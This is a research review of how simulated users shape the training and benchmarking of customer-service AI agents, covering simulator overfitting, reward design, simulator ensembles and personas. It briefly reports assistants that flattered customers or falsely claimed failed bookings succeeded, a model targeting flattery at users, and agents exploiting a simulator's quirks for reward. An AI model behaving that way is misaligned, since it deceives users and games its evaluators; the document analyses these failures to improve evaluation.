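Changing the model that plays the user can change an agent's score a great deal, even if the agent was not trained with any of the models being compared. For example, Phan and colleagues ran a fixed GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, and it succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people but between 82.4% and 84.4% with three frontier models playing the user. With two small general-purpose models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, its success rate was 16.0 and 14.9 points lower than with people. With every simulator trained specifically to imitate users, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure.

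Jain and Sandhu also tested a fixed GPT-5.5 agent with seven user models on 375 tasks. The agent's average score over four domains ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the user model. In retail, it ranged from 58.8% with GPT-5.4-mini to 88.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each pairing ran only once per task, but the 30-point gap across the 114 retail tasks is more than five standard errors.

Scores can also differ between two versions of the same user model. In *Lost in Simulation*, a GPT-4o agent's retail scores differed by almost 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4.5 played the user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate apps and consult a user, is less sensitive to the choice of user model. A GPT-5.5 agent's score there had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across user models, although it was 39.2 with GPT-4.1 and 44.5 with GPT-5.

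These differences are large enough that a raw drop of 10 points on τ-bench or τ²-bench could easily come from difficulty alone, with no overfitting.

### One simulator at two temperatures

The clearest test for overfitting with a language-model user is in *LOGIGEN*, which generates customer-service tasks automatically. Each task has written business rules, a database that enforces them, a description of what the customer wants, and the state in which the database should end up. *LOGIGEN* trains a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice by reinforcement learning on a subset of these tasks, skipping the example conversations that its training normally starts with. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the customer, at temperature 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other.

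Temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model writes one token at a time and gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ. It then picks token i with probability

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Lowering T from 1.0 to 0.1 is equivalent to raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1.0, the first has a probability of 99.9% at 0.1. The low-temperature customer therefore words its replies much more predictably.

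The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned more reward during training, and earned it sooner, than the agent trained with the customer at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers then tested both agents on τ²-bench at different stages of training, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 as the customer. The low-temperature agent's score stayed high throughout with DeepSeek-V3.2, but with GPT-4.1 it rose and then fell, dropping sharply in retail after a peak at around step 600 to 700. The other agent's score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent's.

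The higher training reward is weak evidence of overfitting, because a simulated customer at a temperature of 0.1 may be easier to serve, for example by departing from its instructions less often. The fall with GPT-4.1 is much better evidence. GPT-4.1 didn't become more demanding between step 700 and the end of training, so the agent must have become worse at dealing with it. Memorising the training tasks doesn't explain the fall, because τ²-bench has different tasks and the score with DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't fall on them. A developer who tested on held-out tasks with the same simulated customer would therefore have missed the problem.

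Making a simulated customer more predictable can change which of an agent's strategies succeeds most often. In an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time by asking careful questions. It can also take a shortcut that always works if the customer gives one particular reply and works half the time otherwise. If the customer gives that reply 60% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, the shortcut succeeds in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of conversations, so careful questions are better. If the reply depends on a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.1 makes it more than 98% likely, and the shortcut succeeds almost every time. With a different model that never gives the reply, the shortcut succeeds only half the time. A temperature of 1.0 could therefore keep the agent from favouring the shortcut, but not if the reply is already nearly certain at that temperature.

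*LOGIGEN* attributes the fall to phrasing that draws favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, but it gives no examples. The agent may instead have lost the ability to handle replies that its predictable customer never gave. The paper describes only one training run at each temperature, so luck may explain some of the difference between the two agents. Since no agent trained with GPT-4.1, there is no native score from which to calculate a transfer shortfall. Suh and colleagues also found that assistants with high matched scores could transfer poorly.

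### Why a database check doesn't prevent it

LOGIGEN's reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conversation. It compares the database with the target state. If D₀ is the number of differences at the start and Dₜ the number after turn t, progress is

Pₜ = 1 − min(Dₜ, D₀) / D₀

and the agent earns Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ for the turn. An action that reduces the differences from four to three earns 0.25. An action that breaks a business rule leaves the database unchanged and costs a fixed penalty.

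This stops an agent from earning reward by flattering the customer or by claiming to have made a booking that failed, as the assistants in Williams and colleagues' experiments did. But the average reward also depends on which conversations take place:

average reward = Σ P(conversation) · reward(conversation)

The database check makes the second factor trustworthy. The first factor includes every reply from the simulated user, which the check can't correct. If a certain phrase gets DeepSeek-V3.2 to reveal everything in its instructions, the agent completes the task and the reward is deserved, but the agent has learned to rely on a reply that another customer might not give.

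Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes for a larger size and would accept a gift card if that size is out of stock. One simulated customer explains all of this in its first message, so the agent never needs to ask about alternatives, and the final database state is correct every time. With a simulated customer who mentions only the exchange, the same agent reports that the size is unavailable and closes the conversation without issuing the gift card.

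The most common fault that Jain and Sandhu counted was simulated customers giving information away too early. It occurred 480 times, even though every user model was instructed not to do it. On average, the GPT-5.5 agent's success rate was only 4.3 points lower when this happened. Among successful conversations, those in which the customer gave too much away involved 1.06 fewer tool calls and 0.26 fewer questions from the agent. Successful conversations earn full reward either way, so training with such a customer wouldn't discourage an agent from asking less. Jain and Sandhu trained no agents, so it remains untested whether an agent would lose the habit of asking.

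### Comparing benchmark scores

Published τ²-bench scores come from many different simulated customers. The table below shows some of the scores reported in *LOGIGEN*, averaged over retail, airline and telecom. LOGIGEN-32B is the paper's best agent, and MUA-RL and TOUCAN are competing methods for training agents to use tools.

| Agent | Simulated customer in the test | Average success |
|---|---|---|
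| LOGIGEN-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (its starting model) | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | 80.0% |
| MUA-RL-32B | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% |
| TOUCAN-32B | GPT-4o | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 85.4% |

LOGIGEN-32B was trained and tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, so its headline score is a matched test, although the test tasks were new to it. DeepSeek-V3.2 also played the customer in its example conversations. GPT-5 and MUA-RL-32B were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Comparing them with LOGIGEN-32B changes both the agent and the customer, so the gap in scores is neither a raw drop nor a transfer shortfall. The half-point difference between LOGIGEN-32B and GPT-5 is too small to interpret, because Jain and Sandhu moved one agent's average by 15 points just by changing the customer. LOGIGEN-32B's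 32.5-point lead over MUA-RL-32B is probably too large for the customer alone to explain.

The comparison with Qwen3-32B is fairer because both agents had the same simulated customer. Training raised the score by 38.8 points, but we can't tell from the table how much of that gain would remain with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The temperature experiment is somewhat reassuring because LOGIGEN-32B trained with a customer at temperature 1.0, the setting that held up better. But the agents in that experiment were trained differently, so LOGIGEN-32B would need its own cross-simulator test.

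Later work has used other models to simulate the customer in the same benchmark. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, and Bao and colleagues use gpt-oss-120b. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the τ-bench format to Japanese, notes that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis uses Qwen3-235B. According to Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, the public leaderboard uses GPT-5.2. They used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead and warn readers not to compare their scores directly with the leaderboard's.

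*J-tau* chose its simulated customer more systematically than most. It tested three models as the customer with three agents, and used another language model to check every customer message for errors. It chose GLM-5.2, and also checked that GLM-5.2 didn't make fewer errors as the customer when it was also the agent. This is a sensible way to pick a reliable customer, but an agent can still overfit to an error-free customer if the customer is predictable enough.

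### GPT-4o or a cheaper training simulator

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two language models as training simulators. They built eight environments, ranging from guessing what the user is thinking of to planning a trip, and trained agents with 4 or 8 billion parameters in five of them. Their main agents trained with Qwen3-32B as the user because stronger models were too expensive. They trained other agents with GPT-4o as the user and tested both groups with GPT-4o.

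When GPT-4o was the only test user, the agents trained with it generally scored higher than those trained with Qwen3-32B, which therefore had a transfer shortfall. Qian and colleagues suggest that using the same user in training and testing helped the agents adapt to its way of interacting. They also conclude that stronger simulated users can teach more robust skills. Both explanations fit the result, and a second test with Qwen3-32B as the user would help to separate them. The agents trained with Qwen3-32B should score higher on that test if familiarity with the user matters more than the strength of the training user. Otherwise, the agents trained with GPT-4o should score higher again.

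The paper's more practical conclusion is that agents trained with the cheaper simulator still transfer well. The 4-billion-parameter agent trained with Qwen3-32B averaged 0.527 with GPT-4o as the user, compared with 0.293 for the untrained model. But GPT-4o wasn't a held-out simulator, because before reinforcement learning the agents had been trained on about 1,000 example conversations in each of the five training environments, with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the user. Those examples may account for some of the improvement and for some of how well the agents work with GPT-4o.

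A small trial replaced GPT-4o with real people in two of the games. In the guessing game, the smaller agent's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78 and the larger one's from 0.56 to 0.78. GPT-4o mostly answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints. With 41 puzzles, the two gains are about 1.7 and 2.2 standard errors, so their size is uncertain. Their direction is the opposite of that on τ-bench, where frontier models are much easier to serve than people, so a simulated user can be more helpful than people in one task and less helpful in another.

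### Training with a purpose-built user

Phan and colleagues at Meta used the same kind of environments but tested their agents much more widely. They built a user simulator, MIMESIS, by training a 9-billion-parameter model on the human side of real conversations and on people's explanations of why they wrote each message. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 behaviours seen in real users, such as changing the requirements partway through or refusing to answer a clarifying question.

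Two agents trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, one with a frozen MIMESIS as the simulated user and the other with GPT-5.5. Both were tested in eight environments, three of them not used in training, with nine held-out simulators. Five of the simulators were general models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were simulators released by other researchers. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54, compared with 26.10 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5. Its lead ranged from 1.46 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.55 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

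This is good evidence that the agent trained with MIMESIS transfers better, but it doesn't measure how much either agent overfitted, because the table doesn't give each agent's score with the simulator it was trained with. If the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 40 with GPT-5.5 as the user, its average of 26.10 elsewhere would suggest that much of what it had learned was specific to GPT-5.5, whereas if it scored 27, it probably learned less than the other agent.

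An agent that had overfitted to GPT-5.5 might do relatively well with GPT-5.6, the next model from the same company. But with GPT-5.6, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 trailed the other agent by 4.25 points, which is more than its average deficit. This is only weak evidence against overfitting, because the agent could be exploiting some behavior of GPT-5.5 that GPT-5.6 no longer has.

Winning with all nine users is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two agents appear in every row and one lucky training run could produce the lead in all of them. The experiment can't show which feature of MIMESIS helped, since MIMESIS differs from GPT-5.5 in size, training data and how demanding it is.

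Phan and colleagues trained a third agent with MIMESIS and added coaching. After each conversation, a coaching model read the simulated user's private reasoning and its next message, then wrote a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training gave more weight to the parts of the agent's reply that became more likely once the model had seen the note. The agent never saw these notes during a conversation. Its average with the nine held-out users rose to 31.09, and it improved with every one of them. Using the simulator's private reasoning may have fitted the agent more closely to MIMESIS, but any such effect didn't cancel out the benefit.

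### Tuning without training

Many developers improve a model's harness, meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and automatic checks around it, without ever changing the model's weights. Increasingly, they leave this work to another language model. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents can build customer-facing agents.

Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, had GPT-5.5 read an agent's failed conversations and edit its harness. They kept an edit only if it raised the score on the same batch of training tasks. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the success rate on new τ-bench tasks rose from 35% to 60% for airline and from 48% to 63% for retail. They then used the same harnesses with 17 other open models. Across all 18 models and seven environments, scores improved in 116 of 126 combinations.

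The harnesses clearly transfer between agents, but the evaluations don't show whether they transfer between users, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the customer. An instruction that exploits a habit of that simulated customer will help any agent that follows it, so it could pass this test 18 times and still fail with another customer.

Zhang and colleagues combined both methods. Their agent, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, edited its own written rules after reading its failures and then trained by reinforcement learning. On τ²-bench, the final rules alone raised its success rate from 72.6% to 77.4% in retail and from 56.0% to 68.5% in airline. Adding reinforcement learning raised these rates to 85.1% and 75.5%. They did not use the official tasks for editing, training or choosing a version, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash simulated the customer at every stage, including the final test.

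The simulated customer ran at temperature 0, even lower than the setting that caused trouble in LOGIGEN, but its messages still varied. Between paired runs of the same task with the same random seed, its first message differed 59% of the time. This variation may give some protection against overfitting, but nobody has measured how much.

One of their precautions does address other users. Before accepting a new rule, the model had to search twice for a conversation with a different user in which following the rule would break company policy. If both searches found one, the researchers blocked the rule. They blocked 30 of 220 proposed edits this way. The check catches rules that are too general, such as one that forbids something the policy allows. But it relies on the model to imagine the other user, and it looks for policy violations rather than lower success rates, so a harmless rule that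 works only with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would pass.

Chance can also make a rule look useful. Zhang and colleagues selected tasks the agent had failed, and its success rate on them rose 4.4 points when they reran them without changing the rules. Comparing each new set of rules with the original failures instead of a fresh run would have reversed 22 of 60 decisions about whether to keep the new set. They therefore reran the old and new versions side by side. This removes the false gain from selection, but both versions are still tested with the same simulated customer.

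One advantage of written rules over trained weights is that people can read them. Zhang and colleagues' final harness contains 51 rules. One requires the agent to open the booking instructions as well as the modification instructions when a customer wants to change their baggage, because the allowance appears only in the booking instructions. That rule should help with any customer. A rule that depended on the customer volunteering a fact would be easy to spot in such a list but much harder to find in the weights.

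Neither paper's main results include a second simulated customer, so they can't show how much of the improvement depends on the first. The missing test would be easy to run because Zhang and colleagues have released their rules and trained weights. It would pair GPT-5.2 as the customer with the original agent, the rules alone, the weights alone and the full system. Comparing the gains with those under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would show whether tuning by text transfers better than reinforcement learning.

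## Does training against several simulators prevent overfitting?

Training an agent with an ensemble, a set of different simulators, is a natural way to reduce overfitting because a habit that works with only one simulator earns less reward overall. This doesn't discourage habits that all the simulators reward. In the most thorough experiment, agents trained with a well-chosen ensemble did slightly better than those trained with the best single simulator, while agents trained with a badly chosen ensemble did worse.

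The idea of varying the simulator comes from robotics, where engineers often randomise the simulated physics and sensor noise so that the real world is less likely to fall outside what the robot has practised. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies this technique, called domain randomisation, to tool-using agents, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and mechanical errors with temporary software errors. Researchers who build agents for cooperative games similarly vary the partner, because an agent that has only played with copies of itself can settle on conventions that a new partner doesn't know.

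### The average score or the worst one

Let J(π, k) be the score of policy π with simulator k, and suppose there are K simulators. The simplest objective is the average score:

maximise (1/K) · Σₖ J(π, k)

Training against several simulators removes habits that hurt performance with the other simulators more than they help with one. In the earlier example, only simulator A usually answered bare implicit confirmations. An agent trained equally with A and B would need 12.2 turns on average if it confirmed implicitly and 5 if it confirmed explicitly, so it would learn to confirm explicitly.

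The average still favours a habit whose gain with one simulator outweighs its losses with the rest. The alternative is to maximise the score with whichever simulator the policy serves worst:

maximise minₖ J(π, k)

The two objectives can favor different policies even in the small flight-booking example, where asking for the date and time together is worth 16 + 2p points and asking separately is worth 17. Suppose one simulated user answers double questions 90% of the time and another 30% of the time.

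| Policy | 90% simulator | 30% simulator | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double question | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
| One question at a time | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

A policy trained on the average objective asks the double question, while one trained on the worst-case objective asks single questions. The double question does 0.4 points worse than single questions if real callers resemble the second simulator, but 0.8 points better if they resemble the first.

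The worst-case objective guarantees that if every real user behaves like one of the simulators, in whatever proportions, the agent's average score with them won't be lower than its worst score with any simulator in training. The average objective doesn't guarantee this unless the developer gets the proportions about right.

When an agent is trained to maximise its lowest score across simulators, the hardest simulator dominates training, even if it is hard only because it is broken. In Lin and colleagues' 2021 experiment, no policy succeeded more than 11% of the time with VHUS, so an agent trained this way would mostly have learned to handle that simulator's faults. Minimising the largest transfer shortfall instead can avoid this. In the table, the largest shortfall is 0.4 for the double question and 0.8 for single questions, so the double question is better under this objective. This method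 requires K extra training runs, one to produce a native agent for each simulator.

### MUST

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, trained restaurant-booking agents with several simulators at once, using a framework called MUST. They took six simulators from *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*. Three of these choose the user's acts with an agenda. AgenT words the acts with templates, AgenR retrieves sentences from recorded conversations, and AgenG generates sentences. The other three, RNNT, RNNR and RNN, are neural. Liu and colleagues added a seventh, called GPT, by fine-tuning a small version of GPT-2. They trained with AgenT, AgenR, RNNT and GPT, and held out the other three.

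The simplest way to use four simulators is uniform mixing, which picks one at random for each conversation. Liu and colleagues thought this wasteful because the agent masters some simulators much sooner than others, so they treated the choice of simulator as a multi-armed bandit problem. In the standard version, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to divide the plays between the best machine so far and machines that might turn out better. Under a well-known rule called UCB1, the gambler scores each machine by adding a bonus to its average payout, with larger bonuses for rarely played machines, and plays the one with the highest score.

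Here the machines are simulators, and the payout is how much the agent improves. Unlike a slot machine's payout, this changes over time. It shrinks as the agent masters a simulator and can grow again if the agent starts to forget it. The method, MUST-adaptive, mixes the simulators uniformly for the first 40,000 conversations. After that, it stops every 2,000 conversations to measure the agent's success rate x̄ⱼ with each simulator j over 200 conversations, and computes

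x̂ⱼ = x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln t / Tⱼ)

zⱼ = 1 / (x̂ⱼ − τ · min x̄)

pⱼ = zⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢ

where t is the number of conversations so far, Tⱼ is the number with simulator j, and min x̄ is the lowest of the success rates. The constant τ, set to 0.75, controls how strongly the rule favours difficult simulators. The result, pⱼ, is the probability of choosing simulator j for each conversation until the next update.

At the first update, t = 40,000 and each simulator has 10,000 conversations, so the bonus is √(2 × 10.6 / 10,000) ≈ 0.046 for all four. If the lowest success rate is 60%, the rule subtracts 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 from each x̂. The success rates below are invented.

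| Simulator | x̄ | x̂ | x̂ − 0.45 | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.546 | 1.83 | 16% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.646 | 0.196 | 5.10 | 45% |
| C | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.546 | 1.83 | 16% |
| D | 0.80 | 0.846 | 0.396 | 2.53 | 22% |

The agent now spends nearly half its conversations with the simulator it handles worst, but still trains with the others. In the actual experiment, AgenR was the hardest to learn and got 45.1% of the conversations in this phase. The rule is therefore between the average and worst-case objectives.

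In UCB1, the bonus steers the gambler toward neglected machines, but in MUST's formula it increases x̂, which makes a neglected simulator less likely to be chosen. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time with each of two simulators and has encountered one 2,500 times and the other 40,000 times. The formula gives the neglected simulator a 43% chance of being chosen next, but protecting against forgetting would require more than 50%.

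Liu and colleagues defend the bonus by showing that training without it was slower and reached a lower score. But their version without the bonus sets zⱼ to 1/x̄ⱼ, which also drops the term containing τ. In the worked example, that would cut simulator B's share from 45% to 33%. The worse results may therefore come from concentrating less on difficult simulators rather than from removing the bonus. Two variants that add the bonus after inverting the success rates, so that it does favour neglected simulators, learned about as fast as the original.

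### How MUST's agents performed

Each simulator score below averages success rates over 200 conversations per simulator. The last column comes from five volunteers, who held 50 conversations with each agent.

| Trained with | Four training simulators | Three held-out simulators | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenT | 82.0% | 80.7% | 76% |
| AgenR | 91.3% | 92.3% | 84% |
| RNNT | 57.0% | 72.3% | 34% |
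| GPT | 72.8% | 81.8% | 58% |
| All four, uniform mixing | 91.6% | 93.4% | 92% |
| All four, MUST-adaptive | 91.6% | 94.7% | 92% |

Both ensemble agents have higher averages than every agent trained with one simulator. On each training simulator, they also score within 2 points of the agent trained with that simulator alone, so the four simulators evidently didn't require conflicting behaviour. MUST-adaptive learned faster than uniform mixing, but the two had the same average on the training simulators and the same result with people.

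MUST-adaptive has a much smaller advantage over the AgenR-trained agent than over the other three. On the held-out simulators, it leads the AgenR-trained agent by 2.4 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. The whole lead comes from one simulator, RNN, where MUST-adaptive succeeds 90% of the time and the AgenR-trained agent 82%. The GPT-trained agent reaches 92% there, so MUST-adaptive probably learned to handle RNN from its conversations with GPT.

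In the human trial, the ensemble agents succeeded in 46 of 50 conversations and the AgenR-trained agent in 42. That difference is about 1.2 standard errors if the conversations are independent. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the ensemble beats its best member.

The stronger argument for an ensemble is that a developer usually won't know in advance which simulator is best. A developer who had picked RNNT would have ended up with a policy that had a 99% success rate in the matched test and 34% with people.

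The simulators also have to be mixed throughout training. When Liu and colleagues used them one after another, starting with AgenT and AgenR, the agent's success rate with AgenR reached 93%, then fell to 59.5% after training with RNNT and 47.5% after training with GPT. They also pooled conversations from different simulators and trained one new simulator on them. The agent trained with this merged simulator averaged 91.3% on the held-out simulators and succeeded in 45 of 50 conversations with people, one fewer than the ensemble agents.

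Agents trained with AgenT, RNNT and GPT averaged 85.4% success over all seven simulators. The best agent trained with only one of those three averaged 81.4%, but the agent trained only with AgenR averaged 91.7%. When tested with AgenR, the three-simulator agents succeeded about 55% of the time, almost the same as the agent trained with AgenT alone, so adding the two neural simulators made little difference there.

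### Copies of one simulator

Building several good simulators takes a lot of work, so an alternative is to make variations of one. In *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) started with the agenda-based simulator for MultiWOZ, which they call the expert simulator, and trained small neural networks to imitate it. Each network takes as input the user's goal and everything the agent has done so far, and predicts which dialogue acts the expert simulator would produce next. The networks have the same design but start from different random numbers, so they make different mistakes.

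Those mistakes provide the variety, but they also spoil conversations. A copy may ask for something that makes no sense at that point, and the next turn starts from a situation the expert simulator would never have produced. If a copy makes such an error in 5% of its turns (an invented figure), a 12-turn conversation has a 46% chance of containing at least one, compared with 23% for a 5-turn conversation.

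Tang and colleagues' method, I-SEE, therefore limits how much the agent trains with the copies. The agent first completes conversations with the expert simulator. I-SEE then returns to a random point in one of them and replaces the expert simulator with a randomly chosen copy for at most five turns. Overall, it adds one turn with a copy for every five with the expert simulator, so about a sixth of the training data comes from copies.

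The experiment used three learning algorithms: PPO, which appeared earlier; DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning; and GDPL, which also learns its reward from example conversations. The table shows success rates with the expert simulator.

| Algorithm | Trained with expert only | Trained with copies throughout | I-SEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 77.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| DQN | 74.4% | 72.1% | 85.2% |
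| GDPL | 86.5% | 72.8% | 93.2% |

Training with the copies throughout lowered success by 2.3 to 13.7 points, while using them briefly raised it by 6.6 to 10.8 points. Tang and colleagues tried ensembles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 copies with GDPL and found that five worked best, although the copies' behaviour varied more in the larger ensembles.

These results show that brief use limits the damage from bad copies. They don't show that I-SEE reduces overfitting, because the expert simulator was used in training and was also the only test simulator. The extra turns may have taught the agent to handle rare situations, which would help with other users too, or they may equally have helped it find more of the expert simulator's quirks. Testing with an independent simulator would help distinguish these two possibilities.

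### Why variety matters more than number

Training with an ensemble replaces one simulator's error in a policy's score with the average of K errors. Suppose each error has variance s and any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum has K terms equal to s and K(K − 1) terms equal to r · s. Dividing by K² gives

variance of the average error = s · (r + (1 − r)/K)

Ten simulators with a correlation of 0.8 leave a variance of 0.82s, while four with a correlation of 0.2 leave 0.40s, less than half as much. Adding more simulators with a correlation of 0.8 hardly helps, since even an infinite number would leave 0.80s.

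Smaller errors give the learner less to exploit. In the earlier example of three equally worthless options, the highest estimate averaged 0.85 when the errors had a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over the ten similar simulators would reduce that to 0.77, and averaging over the four different ones to 0.54.

Some of these correlations can be estimated from MUST's human trial, in which people tested seven agents, including the one trained with the merged simulator. A simulator's error on an agent is the agent's success rate with that simulator minus its success rate with people. The largest errors are for the agent trained with RNNT, which succeeded 34% of the time with people. Its success rate was between 23% and 35.5% with the three agenda-based simulators, but between 75.5% and 99% with the four neural ones. Across all seven agents, the errors of RNNT and GPT have a correlation of 0.99,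 while those of RNNT and AgenT have a correlation of −0.49.

Seven agents are very few for such an estimate, and random error in the human success rates makes every correlation look somewhat higher. Still, RNNT and GPT make almost interchangeable errors even though they are different kinds of network, perhaps because both learned from the same 1,310 restaurant conversations. MUST's four simulators were therefore closer to two independent ones. Adding RNNR as a fifth training simulator did not improve results. MUST-adaptive averaged 92.6% over all seven simulators when trained with five, compared with 92.9% when trained with the original four.

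The held-out simulators also resemble the training ones. AgenG uses an agenda, as AgenT and AgenR do, and RNNR differs from RNNT mainly in its wording. High scores with the held-out simulators are therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than the term "held-out" suggests.

All three Cambridge simulators from 2005 rewarded opening with a request for all four slots. The correlation was therefore effectively 1 for that habit, and training with all three would not have removed the habit.

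### When the agent can recognise the simulator

The formula assumes that the agent behaves in the same way with every simulator. But the first message may reveal which simulator is talking, and the agent can then learn a separate exploit for each one. If recognition is perfect and costs nothing, the best possible average is

(1/K) · Σₖ max J(π, k)

which is exactly what K separately trained agents would score. The ensemble then provides no protection.

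In the booking example, suppose the simulator that answers 90% of double questions writes formal sentences and the one that answers 30% writes in fragments. An agent can ask formal writers double questions and everyone else single questions. It averages 17.4 points, more than either fixed policy, but it scores only 16.6 with a real caller who writes formally and is confused by double questions.

Adapting to the user is often desirable, but it becomes a problem when the cue for adapting is an artifact of how the simulators were built. In Zhang, Xie and colleagues' flattery experiments, for instance, the model readily targeted its flattery when it had access to each user's goal.

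Simulators leave recognisable traces. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports that τ²-bench's standard simulated customer opens retail conversations with 72 words on average, compared with 20 for real people. A simple classifier using 19 features of the customer's messages told simulated conversations from human ones with 92% to 99% accuracy. The classifier saw whole conversations, and an agent would need to tell simulators from each other rather than from people. However, an agent could see the length of the opening message from the first turn.

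MUST's agents received a count of the words in the user's latest message as part of their input, so they could have learned to recognise simulators by their wording. Liu and colleagues didn't test for this. A developer could train a classifier to predict the simulator from the first message or two. If it does no better than chance, the agent probably can't tell the simulators apart that early. If it succeeds, the developer could remove the easiest cue by giving all the simulators the same range of writing styles.

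### Personas

When a language model plays the user, a developer can add variety without building another simulator. For example, they can raise the temperature, which seemed to help in *LOGIGEN*, or give the model a different persona for each conversation.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* adds personas, which are instructions about how the simulated customer communicates, and leaves the customer's goal unchanged. One persona might withhold the order number at first and answer only one question at a time. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program that generates the personas. This search keeps versions whose conversations resemble human ones and, as a group, cover the range of human behaviour. When one model played the retail customer, its messages averaged 11.4 words with personas and 54.6 without, while people's averaged 9.2.

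To measure the effect on training, the researchers fine-tuned two agents from a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on successful conversations. One agent learned only from conversations with the standard simulator, and the other learned from a mixture that included personas. Both had the same amount of data and number of training steps. The researchers then tested both agents with four kinds of difficult user developed by another research group: sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused.

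In retail, the average success rate with these users was 18.1% for the untrained model, 21.3% for the standard agent and 25.0% for the persona-trained agent. If each of the 40 test tasks ran once per kind of user, as seems likely from the scores, the persona-trained agent had six more successes than the standard agent in 160 conversations, which is less than one standard error. Five of the six came from confused users. Training on retail and airline together gave averages of 31.7% for the standard agent and 34.1% for the persona-trained one. The airline result is unclear because the paper gives the standard agent's average as 40.0%, but that agent's four scores average 33.8%. The persona-trained agent got 41.3%.

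A trial with 36 people and 239 conversations also favored the persona-trained agent, which succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the standard agent. This difference of 6.9 points is about 1.1 standard errors, and the paper's headline figure of 23% is the relative increase. Comparing the agents within each task gives stronger evidence, with the persona-trained agent having about twice the odds of success. People also reported fewer unwanted actions from it (10.2% compared with 18.6%), a difference of nearly two standard errors. Training with personas probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

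### Uncooperative users

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built specific difficulties into their simulated users instead of searching for them. These users ask for services that don't exist, go off topic, lose their temper, or send messages that are too short or cut off. A separate module tracks what the user has conveyed and makes sure the agent eventually gets everything it needs. Without this module, an agent might fail only because the task had become impossible.

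They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful MultiWOZ bookings with three mixtures of users. "Equal mix" contains the four difficult behaviours in equal proportions, and "weighted mix" contains more incomplete messages. These are the success rates over 89 tasks, each run four times:

| Test user | Cooperative only | Equal mix | Weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% | 91.6% |
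| Unavailable services | 61.2% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Off the subject | 83.1% | 87.4% | 85.7% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% | 82.3% |
| Average | 78.8% | 86.9% | 86.6% |

Training with difficult users raised the average by 8.1 points without hurting performance with cooperative ones. About 60% of the gain came from users who ask for unavailable services. An agent trained only on requests it can fulfill has no reason to learn to decline, so its trouble with these users looks more like a gap in training than the result of exploiting a simulator's quirk.

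The last two columns show the choice between improving the average and improving the worst case. Extra weight on incomplete messages raised the lowest score from 78.4% to 82.3%, while three of the other four scores fell by about 2 points and the average barely changed. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Shim and colleagues recommend equal proportions by default, and more weight on a particular kind of customer when a service has to meet a minimum standard for everyone.

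The agents trained on the equal and weighted mixes had already encountered every behaviour in this test, generated by the same simulator. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to handle difficulties its developer anticipated, but they provide little evidence about difficulties the developer overlooked, where an ensemble's protection matters most.

### Several simulators or one better one?

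A developer with a fixed budget could build several simulators or improve one. No published study appears to have compared the two options at equal cost, counting both simulator development and training conversations.

MUST comes closest to answering this question, but its results depend on which simulators are available. An agent trained with AgenR alone scored 6.3 points higher than one trained with the other three simulators, and training with all four added about 1 point over AgenR alone. The simulators' quality mattered more than their number in that experiment, but Liu and colleagues could identify AgenR as the best training simulator only after training and testing an agent with each one.

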